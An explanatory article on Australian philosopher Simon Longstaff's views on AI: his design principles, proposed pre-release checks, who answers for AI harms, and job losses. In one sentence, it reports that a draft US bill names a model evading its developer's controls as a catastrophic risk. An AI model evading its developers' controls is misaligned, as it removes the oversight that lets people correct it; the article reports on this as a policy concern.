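# Simon Longstaff's public commentary on artificial intelligence and its risks

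## Who is Simon Longstaff, and what are his views on AI based on?

Simon Longstaff is an Australian philosopher who has led The Ethics Centre in Sydney since 1991 and has commented publicly on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2018. He was the Centre's first executive director, and he trained in law and philosophy rather than computing. The Centre is an independent, secular charity that promotes ethical decision-making. An Anglican parish set it up in 1989 as the St James Ethics Centre, to work with businesses in the city, and it became independent of the church in 1996.

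Longstaff left school at 16 and cleaned toilets on Groote Eylandt, a remote mining island in the Gulf of Carpentaria, before training as a paramedic and fire officer. He later earned a doctorate at Cambridge on the theory and practice of democracy. According to his biography in The Ethics Centre's technology report *Ethical By Design* (2018), he helped to establish an ethical oath for bankers and ethics classes in primary schools while at the Centre, and co-founded the Festival of Dangerous Ideas, a public festival of talks. He also led a review of the culture of Australian cricket after the ball-tampering scandal of 2018. In November 2026, he was still writing about the scandal, urging the players to give a full account of what happened in *Can Australian cricket find one truth?* (Longstaff, 2026). Much of his standing comes from this kind of work on how people in organisations come to do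 things they later can't believe they did.

Longstaff's only visible tie to AI research is a slight one to Gradient Institute, an Australian group that studies and builds machine learning systems. Its *Our Team* page lists him by his Ethics Centre title and gives no role. He probably is, or was, a member of its advisory board rather than a researcher. The institute's *Advisory Board* page describes the board as a group of experts from fields including moral philosophy.

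Longstaff gives the fullest statement of his views in an interview for the podcast *In the Blink of AI*, from the network Day One, recorded between about April and June 2026. In it he traces his way of thinking back to Groote Eylandt, where local Aboriginal people, one of whose clans adopted him, took him to the end of a wharf and told him to look for dolphins. When he saw none, they explained that he should have looked for the pattern the sea makes and the way dolphins change it, instead of looking for dolphins. Longstaff says he has looked for patterns ever since, and he argues about AI in a similar way. He compares new developments to older institutions that resemble them, such as the testing of medicines or a minister's responsibility for a department. This makes him easy to follow, but the strength of each argument depends on how closely the two cases match.

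### Ethics as examined choice

Longstaff distinguishes ethics from morality. He told Day One that people can live a moral life out of habit, telling the truth or giving generously because their parents or their faith raised them that way. An ethical life is an examined one, in the sense of Socrates's claim that the unexamined life is not worth living. The ethical person may end up with the same values as the moral one, but has asked whether they are the right values and whether they fit the case at hand. Many philosophers use the two words interchangeably, so this distinction is Longstaff's choice, but he sticks to it. In a 2026 essay on complexity, he used it to answer the worry that fixed principles make people rigid, arguing that people who live ethically keep re-examining their principles, which keeps the principles alive.

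On this view, people are already doing ethics when they wonder whether to buy caged or free-range eggs, or ask what a piece of technology is for. Longstaff therefore objects to treating ethics as an optional extra to be added later, because a company that has decided what to build has already made ethical choices, well or badly. But the definition is so broad that it also covers an engineer who asks which feature to ship first, and Longstaff needs principles to separate good reflection from poor.

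### The 2018 principles

Longstaff and the moral philosopher Matthew Beard set out their principles for technology in *Ethical by Design*, published in September 2018. The paper offers designers one framework for every kind of technology, from algorithms to wheelbarrows. Longstaff and Beard are mainly interested in cases where nobody notices an ethical problem, because they think people already reflect fairly well on killer robots and nuclear power. They start from the premise that human beings matter in a special way. To arrive at their principles, they compare what several moral theories recommend and adjust the results until they fit together, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

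| Principle | What Beard and Longstaff ask of designers |
|---|---|
| Ought before can | Ask why a thing should exist before asking whether it is possible |
| Non-instrumentalism | Serve people, and never use them as components |
| Self-determination | Protect the freedom of everyone the design affects, non-users included |
| Responsibility | Foresee the uses that people may find for the thing, and design for them |
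| Net benefit | Do more good than harm, and reduce the harm even then |
| Fairness | Justify any difference in how the design treats different groups |
| Accessibility | Design with the most vulnerable user in mind |
| Purpose | Solve a genuine problem, and be honest about the limits of the solution |

The responsibility principle relies on the idea of an affordance, a use that a thing's design makes possible, whether or not the designer intended it. For example, a park bench can be used for sleeping as well as sitting.

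The principle "ought before can" governs the other seven. Philosophers have long accepted that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beard and Longstaff add that the fact that something can exist doesn't show that it should. Longstaff also says "can does not imply should", referring to people in the technology industry who treat being able to build something as permission to build it. He expects most reasonable people to accept the principle, but he and Beard make two further claims that give it force. The first is that designers should start by asking why to build a technology, since the best protection against a harmful one is that it doesn't exist, and they give up that protection once they build it. The second is that ethics ranks above every other consideration, so no invention is useful or ground-breaking enough to justify ignoring ethical concerns.

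Steven Pinker, a psychologist, argued in 2015 that bioethicists should get out of the way of research because people die when it is delayed. Beard and Longstaff concede that they do. They describe designers as caught in a double bind and say that teams must work out the balance between innovation and restraint before the moment of decision, but they don't say how long a team that stops to ask should wait. They respond more briskly to the excuse that somebody else will build the technology anyway, replying that loved ones will die some day too, and that this would not justify killing them for money. Their reply works against developers who simply want profit, but not against a developer who believes that a rival's version would be more dangerous, because that developer claims to be making the potential victims safer by going first.

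Their case study applies the framework to COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that some US states used to help decide prison sentences by predicting whether an offender would reoffend. It was right about 60% of the time for both black and white offenders, but it tended to overestimate the risk for black offenders and underestimate it for white ones, even though race was not among its inputs. Beard and Longstaff note that equal accuracy and equal severity of error are mathematically incompatible in this case.

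Some invented numbers make the conflict easier to see. Suppose that in two groups of 100 offenders, 50 people in group A and 30 in group B will reoffend. The software catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and its "high risk" label is correct 60% of the time in each. In group A it labels 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend, or 40%. In group B it labels 30 people, including 12 of the 70 who would not reoffend, or about 17%. The label is correct equally often in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get it in group A.

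Beard and Longstaff suggest that courts should see a statement of limitations beside each score, and that designers should check the data for stand-ins for race and model the results more fully before use. They also ask whether a flawed program might still improve on human judges, whose sentencing is inconsistent, though they cite one study in which people predicted reoffending slightly better than the software. They never say which kind of fairness should take priority. This is an important gap because they also hold that a single feature that breaches the principles makes a whole product unsatisfactory. On a strict reading, this would rule out any risk score wherever reoffending rates differ between groups, and the same arithmetic applies to a judge who makes the predictions without software.

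### The 2019 column and the untrained developer

Six months after the report, Longstaff (2019) turned to the people who build AI systems in *How will we teach the robots to behave themselves?*, a column first published in the Australian Financial Review. He argues that almost any technology that can do good can also do harm. AI produces knowledge faster than any human can, but it lacks nuanced human judgement, so people must supply the restraint. When technical mastery comes without restraint, he writes, "the result is tyranny". He says society naively assumes that coders and developers have the ethical skill to provide it, although their courses have hardly begun to teach that skill. He wants investment in teaching ethics as applied to technology, and he wants developers to put ethics at the core of a system from the start.

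Longstaff had already used a milder version of the tyranny line in 2018. *Longstaff*, Riley's interview with him for the news site InnovationAus, quotes him as saying that mastery without restraint is the "seed of tyranny". The interview also explains the mechanism more clearly than the column does. People gain a powerful new way of doing something, fail to hold back, and become corrupted by it, so the tyrants are human. Longstaff's example is a house with internet-connected devices and an electronic door lock, where a security agency listens in, draws the wrong conclusion and locks the occupant inside. "Seed" is the easier word to defend. He says the pattern appears throughout history, but the column names no tyranny that arose this way.

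In the interview, Longstaff also argues that engineers must write ethics into a neural network at the beginning because they cannot follow its logic step by step. This is difficult because engineers don't write a network's behaviour line by line. They choose the data, the training goal and the tests, and then find out what the network has learned. To build ethics in, they need training methods that reliably produce the behaviour they want. Beard and Longstaff deliberately leave such technical questions to the designers, partly because they fear that a set of rules would encourage mere compliance.

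In 2018, Longstaff did not want more regulation because he thought it could stifle innovation. He relied instead on ethical frameworks and organisational culture. By 2026 he was suggesting an approval process for the most serious AI systems, which would reduce the responsibility placed on individual engineers.

### Would training change what companies build?

Education is still his first choice. When Georgie Healy, who hosts the Day One podcast, asked what one thing he would change about AI if he had a magic wand, he said he would "educate the people who are building it to understand core ethical frameworks". They could then build those frameworks into their systems.

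For that to work, an engineer has to notice a problem that would otherwise have been missed, care enough to raise it, and have the power to change the product. Training could plausibly help engineers notice problems, but Beard and Longstaff themselves give some of the best reasons to doubt that it would help with the rest. They admit that malpractice continues in medicine despite its clear ethical guidelines and case studies. They also note that companies divide work among small teams that have little say over the final result. And they describe the scientists of the Manhattan Project as acutely aware of the moral choices in front of them, yet that awareness did not stop the scientists from building the bomb, whether or not building it was right.

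Beard and Longstaff's most vivid evidence for education is a story from the Vietnam War. An officer found a young marine pointing his rifle at a Vietnamese woman's head. The officer said, "Marines don't do that," rather than reciting military law, and the marine lowered the weapon. Beard and Longstaff want designers to have a professional identity that strong. But the officer reminded the marine of the standards of his own group, and the marine needed no ethical theory to respond. They also cite experiments and surveys in which people with a firmer belief in free will cheated less and scored better on job performance. Those findings suggest that abstract beliefs can affect conduct, but the studies didn't test ethics teaching or anything that engineers make.

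Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* reports that Luke Munn, a media scholar in New Zealand, points to more than 80 lists of AI principles and complains that most are vague and many lack any means of enforcement. Munn would rather focus on accountability and auditing. His criticism applies less to Beard and Longstaff than to most, since they propose that an independent third party check a designer's evidence before release. They leave governments to decide whether any of their proposals should be compulsory. Australia's government published eight voluntary principles in November 2019, and Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) now refers companies to guidance from October 2025 that sets out six governance practices.

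Ethics training probably does the most good in companies where someone can stop a launch on ethical grounds, and fairly little elsewhere. Longstaff makes a stronger claim: if he could make only one change, it would be education. He said this in a quick-answer round, where nobody would expect evidence, but he also gave none in his column, where he had room for it.

### The 2026 edition and his main statements

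The Ethics Centre published an AI edition of the principles on 11 May 2026. The Centre's *Introducing Ethical by Design* (2026) credits the edition to Aubrey Blanche, its director of ethical advisory and strategic partnerships, not to Longstaff. The Centre's *Ethical By Design* (2026) says Blanche spent more than 13 years in multinational technology companies. Blanche builds on the 2018 framework and pairs each of eight principles with practical actions. The Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026) presents the application to AI as the new part, including the environmental impact of training and running large models, the hidden labour of people who label data and moderate content, and the risks of synthetic content.

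Beard and Longstaff had raised a similar concern about hidden labour in 2018, when they criticised reCAPTCHA, the test web users take to prove they are human, because the answers helped train AI without most users' knowledge. The Centre plans to base its advisory work with organisations on the new edition, so it has its own interest in persuading companies that they need such a framework.

Longstaff's main statements on AI in his own words run as follows:

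- 2018, before the report: the InnovationAus interview, on restraint, foreseeable misuse and opaque neural networks.
- September 2018: *Ethical by Design*, with Beard.
- 5 March 2019: the column on ethics training for developers.
- 27 February 2024: Longstaff (2024), in *AI might pose a risk to humanity*, called for urgent debate about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and for equal attention to economics and politics.
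- 2 September 2025: Longstaff (2025), in *AI and rediscovering our humanity*, took up general automation and the work that only people can do.
- About April to June 2026: the *In the Blink of AI* interview, on the release of AI systems, responsibility, jobs and military use.

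## What does he ask of an AI system before its release, and who answers for its harms?

Longstaff's 2026 proposal, which he described to Day One, leaves developers free to build whatever AI system they like if they meet four conditions. They must be able to say what the system's core values and principles are, though they choose these themselves. They must show how the finished system embodies them. They must build it so that a "disinterested third party" can confirm that the values are still there. And they must preserve the record of the system's origins for as long as anyone uses it, with a tool such as a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

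He asks nothing further of simple systems that automate routine tasks. A system that could do extreme harm would also have to pass an approval process like the one for medicines, in which its maker shows that it has a clear purpose, achieves it and is safe. His example is Claude Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic. He had already compared AI to medicines in an interview with the Law Society Journal, probably in 2023. He said there that a technology "shouldn't be released into the world if it's incapable of any control", and cited thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, as a case where the maker was ultimately responsible for the harm.

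Longstaff says none of this would hold back innovation, because makers would still decide which values to choose and how to build them in. He compares this to ballet dancers, who need a firm floor and could not perform on a bed of jelly. His argument is reasonable for a company that would have tested its product anyway, but a small developer would still have to find the money and time for outside checks.

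The hardest condition to meet is showing that the values are present in the finished system, because Longstaff still holds, as he did in 2018, that nobody can follow a neural network's reasoning step by step. The network turns an input into an output using numerical settings, often billions of them, that it acquires in training. Engineers can read every one of those numbers and still be unable to say why the system turned down a particular loan. As of late 2026, researchers can interpret parts of a large model's workings but can't fully explain how it reached a given answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still lists how well developers can look inside a model among the things that decide whether they keep control of it.

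A third party can check a system's behaviour. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, distinguish understanding how a system works, which has long been infeasible for complex models, from verifying that it does its job, which often remains feasible. For instance, if a system highlights where two documents disagree, a person can read both and see whether it found the right points. An auditor could send a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's suburb and compare its decisions. Longstaff's condition is workable if "show" means tests of this kind, but they give weaker assurance than he describes, because a system can pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tried.

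A blockchain also solves less than he suggests. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of a model's files, and anyone can later check whether the files have changed. But new instructions or a connection to new tools can change how the model behaves even if its files stay the same.

### Handguns and deepfakes

Longstaff wants makers to limit a system's affordances, the uses it makes possible, to reasonable ones. His example is a handgun. Anyone, including a child, can fire an ordinary one, but if the manufacturer puts a fingerprint reader in the grip, only the licensed owner can. He also gave LSJ this example, and said that once the technology exists, a manufacturer that keeps selling guns without it is responsible for failing to limit their uses.

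Users had made deepfakes, realistic fake images of people, with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Georgie Healy asked Longstaff whether Grok or the users were at fault, since the model doesn't know what a deepfake is and only produces images from patterns. He returned to his handgun example, saying that when a child picks up a gun and accidentally kills another child, the manufacturer bears at least part of the responsibility because it had the means to prevent this. Likewise, he said, makers who know that a language model will amplify human biases and do nothing about it are responsible for outcomes that are "unintended but nonetheless predictable".

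The model's knowledge is irrelevant to this test. xAI would share the blame if it could foresee that people would make degrading images of others and had a workable way to stop them. It is hard to deny that xAI could foresee this, since people had misused similar image tools for years, and a developer can at least make a tool refuse the most obvious requests. The users remain responsible too, because Longstaff assigns the manufacturer only a share of the blame.

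The handgun is a simpler case than the chatbot, though. A fingerprint reader only controls who can fire a gun, and the licensed owner can still shoot somebody. To prevent abusive deepfakes, a chatbot's maker has to control what people produce, which means judging each request. A filter strict enough to stop every abusive image would probably block some satire, while a looser one would let some abuse through. Longstaff's principle gives a firm answer about a maker that did nothing, but it is much less help in judging one that took some precautions and could have taken more.

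### Can regulators treat AI like a medicine?

Regulators approve a medicine for a stated use, and they can test it because they know which illness it should treat, who will take it and at what dose. This approach suits an AI system that looks for cancer in tissue samples. It doesn't suit a general-purpose model that drafts contracts, writes software and gives advice about a divorce, because nobody can list all its uses in advance, let alone test each one. Developers also replace their models quickly, so a slow approval process might finish after the product was obsolete. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

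Regulators could avoid the problem by testing for particular dangers instead of particular uses. For example, they would test whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, but not whether it gives good advice about divorce. Anthropic's proposals in the US take roughly this approach. Amodei's essay of November 2026 outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems. The government could block risky training.

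Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers by October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

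Neither the Grok deepfakes nor an unfair loan model would come near that threshold, but Longstaff's four conditions would apply to both, which is the main advantage of his broader approach. However, he would require approval only at release. A medicine does no harm while it sits in the laboratory, but a company can use a powerful model for its own research long before releasing it. Unlike Longstaff's approval requirement, Amodei's limits on training and self-improvement address that risk.

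It is also unclear who counts as disinterested. The draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment does not depend on the results. This rules out an outright bribe, but an evaluator who hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. Longstaff doesn't say who would pay the evaluators.

### What if the values are bad?

Longstaff tells developers that the choice of values is "entirely up to you". So a company could declare that its companion app exists to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible, show that it does this, pass an independent check and meet all four conditions. The principles he wrote with Beard in 2018 would rule out the app, because they forbid designers from using people as components. The approval requirement would stop it only if regulators classed it as a serious case.

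A company that chooses its own values and is checked only against them is still largely regulating itself. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned in his November essay against trusting big tech to regulate itself. Longstaff seems to expect customers to pressure companies. He advises people to ask a supplier what values it has embedded in a system and how it monitors them, and to go elsewhere if it can't answer. This may help customers, but other people a system harms, such as the woman in a deepfake or the rejected loan applicant, never chose the supplier.

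Vague values are probably a more common problem than wicked ones. An independent checker can't confirm that a system is "beneficial" until someone defines what would count as failing. Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 weighted criteria to assess what these frameworks commit each company to do.

### Necessary fictions

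If a system does harm even after its makers have met every condition, Longstaff says that the chief executive of the firm that deploys it is responsible, though she could not have known what was happening inside it. He calls this a necessary fiction, saying that "we must assume that you did know."

When an opaque AI system goes wrong, the person in charge can truthfully say that she could not have known. Longstaff does not accept this as an excuse, and cites the doctrine of ministerial responsibility in Australian government as a precedent. A minister cannot monitor every public servant and every system in a department, but still answers to parliament for what goes wrong. Otherwise, Longstaff says, a democracy could not hold power accountable. He adds that ministers are "all volunteers" who know what they are in for. In the same way, a firm that decides to use an opaque system accepts responsibility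 for what the system produces.

The two kinds of ignorance differ. A minister can usually ask somebody in the department why a decision was made, but there may be nobody who can explain a neural network's decision. Holding the chief executive responsible doesn't enable her to find out how the model reasons, but it can give her a reason to test it more thoroughly, insure against its mistakes or decide not to use it.

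A bank's loan model shows when we need the fiction that an executive knew about a harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply from each of two suburbs, with similar incomes, debts and repayment records. The model approves 700 from one suburb and 450 from the other. Although nobody at the bank can explain why the model rejected a particular applicant, anyone there could have counted the approvals. If the chief executive never asked for the count, she was negligent in the ordinary sense, because she should have known about the gap, and we don't need to pretend that she did.

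Now suppose the bank ran every reasonable test and the model was still unfair to a group too small to show up in the results, such as recent widows whose household accounts had been in their husbands' names. This time the chief executive could not have known. Longstaff needs his fiction only in cases like this, where blaming her seems least fair.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an AI system has caused harm and no person seems to have had the control and knowledge that blame normally requires. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) separate four meanings of "responsible" that are often confused. A person can be a cause of the harm, hold a role with duties attached, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. For moral responsibility, they require that the person could practically have chosen otherwise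 and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

The careful bank's chief executive helped cause the harm, had duties in her role, and could have chosen not to use the model. She could foresee that it would make some mistakes, but not this one, so it would be unfair to blame her for what happened to the widows. It might be fair to blame her for choosing a system whose mistakes she could not find, especially if a simpler one would have been adequate.

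Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap. He argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver still can't say the accident has nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what he did and an acknowledgement of his part in it. If he took proper care, he can say so and escape blame. He can give this answer without a detailed explanation of the accident.

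On Kiener's view, Longstaff can have most of what he wants without anyone pretending that the chief executive understood the model. She can tell the widows what the bank tested, what it missed and what it will now do for them.

Many other people would also have to answer for the harm, since engineers, testers, regulators and users all had duties and may all have contributed to it. Kiener admits that it is impractical to hold everyone responsible and arbitrary to pick out a few. Longstaff's rule is useful here because it makes one person responsible in advance. Kiener suggests that people can take responsibility by declaring it, which lets others hold them to account without injustice. Longstaff's remark about volunteers works in a similar way, since a chief executive who took the job knowing the rule can hardly complain when people hold her responsible.

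Naming a senior person as responsible also protects junior staff. Porter and colleagues warn that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, whom other scholars have called a "moral crumple zone". After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver faced criminal liability. She had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures. Longstaff's rule might let a system's maker off too lightly, but his proviso limits that risk by making the firm that deploys the system responsible only to the extent that the makers have met their own obligations.

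Schmitz and Bryson come close to Longstaff's view when they describe holding elected figures responsible for what a bureaucracy does as a "useful fiction". But they also argue that nobody can legitimately blame a person for outputs that no human can verify as right or wrong, even within an agreed range of certainty. They want public bodies to use only systems whose work people can check, and to keep clear lines of human accountability. This is probably the better rule for a welfare office or a bank because it prevents some of the harm, whereas Longstaff's rule mainly determines who answers for it afterwards.

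The law can already make people pay without pretending that they knew. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it took care. Under vicarious liability, an employer can owe compensation for wrongs its employees commit, whether or not it knew about them. One common justification is that the firm that profits from an activity is usually best placed to test it, insure it or stop it. The drawback is that some firms will avoid useful systems. For example, a hospital might shelve a diagnostic tool that makes fewer mistakes than its doctors. Still, if a chief executive could not have known, it is reasonable to demand compensation from her firm but not to send her to prison.

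### Punishment and Robodebt

Longstaff's comments to LSJ suggest that he would agree. He said that a court must try people and find them guilty, which includes going through the elements of fault, before the state punishes them. He thinks the public will trust the system only if it punishes the guilty, and in proportion to the crime. Someone who "knew" only by a fiction is not guilty in that sense, so on his principles the necessary fiction can justify a resignation, compensation or a public explanation, but not punishment. He also said that an AI system has no guilty mind, so responsibility passes to the people around it, much as company directors answer for failures of workplace safety.

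LSJ asked him about Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically raised debts against welfare recipients. Longstaff expected some victims to want restitution and others retribution. He thought retribution would most likely fall on the ministers responsible, because they are actual people who had the power to allow or stop the scheme. But he also imagined victims wanting retribution against the person who made the machine, programmed it and was in charge of it, and in a government department one person rarely does all three.

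Robodebt, which LSJ calls an AI process, did not use machine learning. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on income averaging. This assumed that people earned a steady income all year, as Austaxpolicy notes in an article by an expert who reported to the commission. A student might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging her $26,000 over all 26 fortnights would make it look as if she had earned, and hidden, $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The scheme could then demand money she did not owe.

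LSJ's figure of over 443,000 people also looks slightly wrong, perhaps because of a misprint. *Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, refers to more than 500,000 victims but does not explain how it counted them.

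Ministers could be held responsible for Robodebt without a necessary fiction, because anyone could follow the arithmetic. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Robodebt is therefore more useful as a test of ministerial responsibility, which worked badly, than as an example of an opaque machine. The government introduced the scheme in 2015 and persisted with it until November 2019, although the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that it was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In a statement, the Prime Minister, a political opponent of the ministers, accused them of dismissing or ignoring warnings for almost five years.

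The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The royal commission followed in 2022, after a change of government. Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", SBS reports, but she thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and recommended higher welfare payments instead.

Litigation and an election did much of what ministerial responsibility should have done sooner. A bank's chief executive, unlike a minister, doesn't answer to a parliament. A rule naming her as responsible does very little for the people the bank wrongly rejected unless a court or regulator can make the bank compensate them.

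## What does he expect AI to do to jobs, and what does he think only people can do?

Longstaff expects machines to take over most paid jobs, and he thinks this could turn out very well for a country that plans for it. He made the case in his February 2024 essay and extended it in September 2025 and in the 2026 interview. He argues that competition will push firms to replace workers wherever machines are cheaper, and that this time the middle class will suffer at least as much as the working class. He warns that an angry middle class is politically dangerous, and that a government that relies on taxing wages will collect less just as more people need its help.

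In 2025 Longstaff went a little further, writing that the middle class would probably be hit harder than the working class, because many of the tasks that an expert system can do better are well-paid ones in banking, insurance and the professions.

### Do cheaper machines mean fewer jobs?

Longstaff argued in 2024 that when labour costs more than capital, the cheaper option "will always win in a competitive environment". This is a good reason to expect firms to adopt AI, but it doesn't follow that they will employ fewer people. Suppose a hypothetical accounting firm prepares 1,000 tax returns a year at four hours each, or 4,000 hours in all. AI cuts the time to two hours per return, and the firm lowers its price. If it then attracts 1,500 returns, it needs only 3,000 hours and some accountants lose their jobs, but if it attracts 2,500, it needs 5,000 hours and has to hire.

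Economists call the loss of work to machines displacement. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), a report from the federal employment department (DEWR), describes two effects that offset it: higher productivity, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do, and the creation of new tasks. In the past, these effects have usually been enough to make up for displacement. According to *Technology Investment and AI* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), earlier technologies have generally created more work than they replaced.

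Longstaff thinks the optimists are relying too much on that history, and he may be right. The accounting firm hires only because each return still takes two hours of somebody's time. If AI could do the whole return, extra customers would bring no work for accountants. So a lot depends on how often AI can finish a job alone, and this has changed quickly. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and checked how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, since they come with a written brief and end with a finished product, but such a steep rise makes it risky to assume that people will always be needed for part of the work.

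### The employment figures so far

AI has had little visible effect on total employment. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and February 2026, DEWR found that employment grew by 5.6% in the fifth of Australian occupations most exposed to automation by AI, and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Its model of 355 occupations suggests that employment in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average was about 2% lower than its earlier trend implied. But the result is not statistically significant under two other measures of exposure, and clerical jobs were declining long before ChatGPT.

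*Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major, 2026), a Reserve Bank staff note, also finds little evidence of disruption, with tentative signs of weakness among young workers in exposed occupations. Major notes that if AI reduced employment across the board, comparing exposed and unexposed occupations would not detect it, because employment would fall in both.

Overall unemployment has since risen, from 4.2% in February 2026 to 4.9% in October, though Econbrowser's *Australia Employment Declines below Consensus* (2026) quotes a report that attributes this to the year's five interest rate increases. Information Age's *AI is reducing job vacancies in these Australian industries* (2026) cites an Australian Bureau of Statistics survey in which only 3.8% of businesses said that AI had reduced their job vacancies, while 0.6% said it had increased them. About 8% expected a reduction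 over the following year.

Larger firms may be more pessimistic. AAP's *The roles expected to be in hot demand from AI boom* reports that the Reserve Bank surveyed more than 100 firms, and just over half expected AI to reduce their headcount within three years, leaving aside anything else that might lead them to hire.

Some American figures are more alarming. BIEN, a network that campaigns for basic income, reports in *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income* (2026) that US employers cited AI for 38,579 of the 97,006 job cuts they announced in May 2026. But employers may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, and announced cuts don't account for people hired in the same month.

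Payroll records are better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs in the US, but a widening gap between workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI and those in less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second, which leaves the first about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace. This is mostly because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap, because it shrinks when they account for education and some of it appeared before AI was in wide use.

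All of this fits both the early stages of what Longstaff predicts and a modest change that goes no further. If he is right, the gap should spread to experienced workers.

### An angry middle class

Exposure to AI does reach well into the middle class. Software developers and clerical workers are among the most exposed, and Global Government Forum's *Australian government report warns women and graduates most at risk* (2026) adds accountancy and advertising. But the most exposed jobs also include telemarketing and filing, which few people would call privileged. In the US, mainly people early in their careers are losing out, and they don't yet have an established position to lose.

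Longstaff told Day One that a disgruntled middle class has led every revolution, with the working class as its foot soldiers, and he named the French, American and Russian revolutions. The French Revolution fits this claim best, since lawyers and officials dominated the assembly that took power in 1789. But George Washington and Thomas Jefferson were among their colony's large landowners. In Russia, striking workers and mutinous soldiers brought down the tsar in early 1917 while Lenin, who had trained as a lawyer, was still in exile. Longstaff is wrong that the middle class led every revolution, since enslaved people in Haiti rose up in 1791 and eventually defeated France.

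The weaker claim that educated people often lead revolutions still holds. They also lead most political parties, charities and trade unions, because they have the time, contacts and confidence to do it. From this we can infer who would probably lead a revolt, but not how likely a revolt is. To know that, we would also have to count the times when a middle class's position worsened and it did not revolt. The milder warning in his 2024 essay, that even a successful transition will cause social and political friction, is easier to accept.

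Some in government hope for the opposite. Eight days after Longstaff's 2025 essay, a minister said in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2025) that AI could help build an economy with plentiful middle-class jobs if governments listened and put workers at the centre.

### A tax base built on wages

Longstaff's worry about tax has firmer support. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Australia's Tax Mix* (2024) describes a strong and growing reliance on personal income tax. This tax made up 50.5% of Commonwealth tax revenue in 2022–23, and the Treasury expects 58.4% by 2062–63, according to Johnson in *Why Labor is addicted to income tax revenue*. So the government expects to rely more on taxing wages over the same decades in which Longstaff expects wages to dry up. His two fears also reinforce each other, because higher earners pay a larger share of their income in tax, so losing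 an accountant's job costs the government more than losing a cleaner's.

Brookings' *Future tax policy* warns that even modest job displacement could strain public finances when people most need a safety net. When a machine replaces a worker, much of the income moves from wages to profits, where the government has to find a way to tax it. Longstaff asks whether it should tax automated systems, raise company taxes or broaden the consumption tax, but he doesn't choose among them.

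Tse (2026) reports in *GST over a digital services tax for AI* that Matt Nolan, a researcher at the e61 Institute, thinks people overstate AI's effect on tax. Nolan would rely more on the goods and services tax (GST). Its advantage is that the government collects it where the customer is, even if the company is in California. But poorer households spend more of their income, so the GST takes a larger share from them.

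### Work without jobs

Longstaff distinguishes work, which is any meaningful activity, from a job, which is paid employment. Parents who raise children are working, as are elders and artists who sustain a culture, even if nobody employs them. In the 2025 essay, Longstaff says we need jobs mainly for the income. If so, a society could lose most of its jobs and still have plenty of worthwhile work, provided it found another way to give people an income.

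Jobs give people more than money, though. Georgie Healy told Longstaff that she had struggled to adjust even to moving from full-time to more flexible hours, because she was so used to the structure. An unpaid carer may do more good than an advertising executive but have less company, less status and no weekends.

Longstaff offers two precedents. The citizens of ancient Athens spent their days in the courts and the assembly, and Indigenous Australians before colonisation divided theirs between family, art, spiritual life and finding food, without employers. He acknowledges that slaves did much of the labour in Athens, and proposes that machines take their place, which would remove the cruelty.

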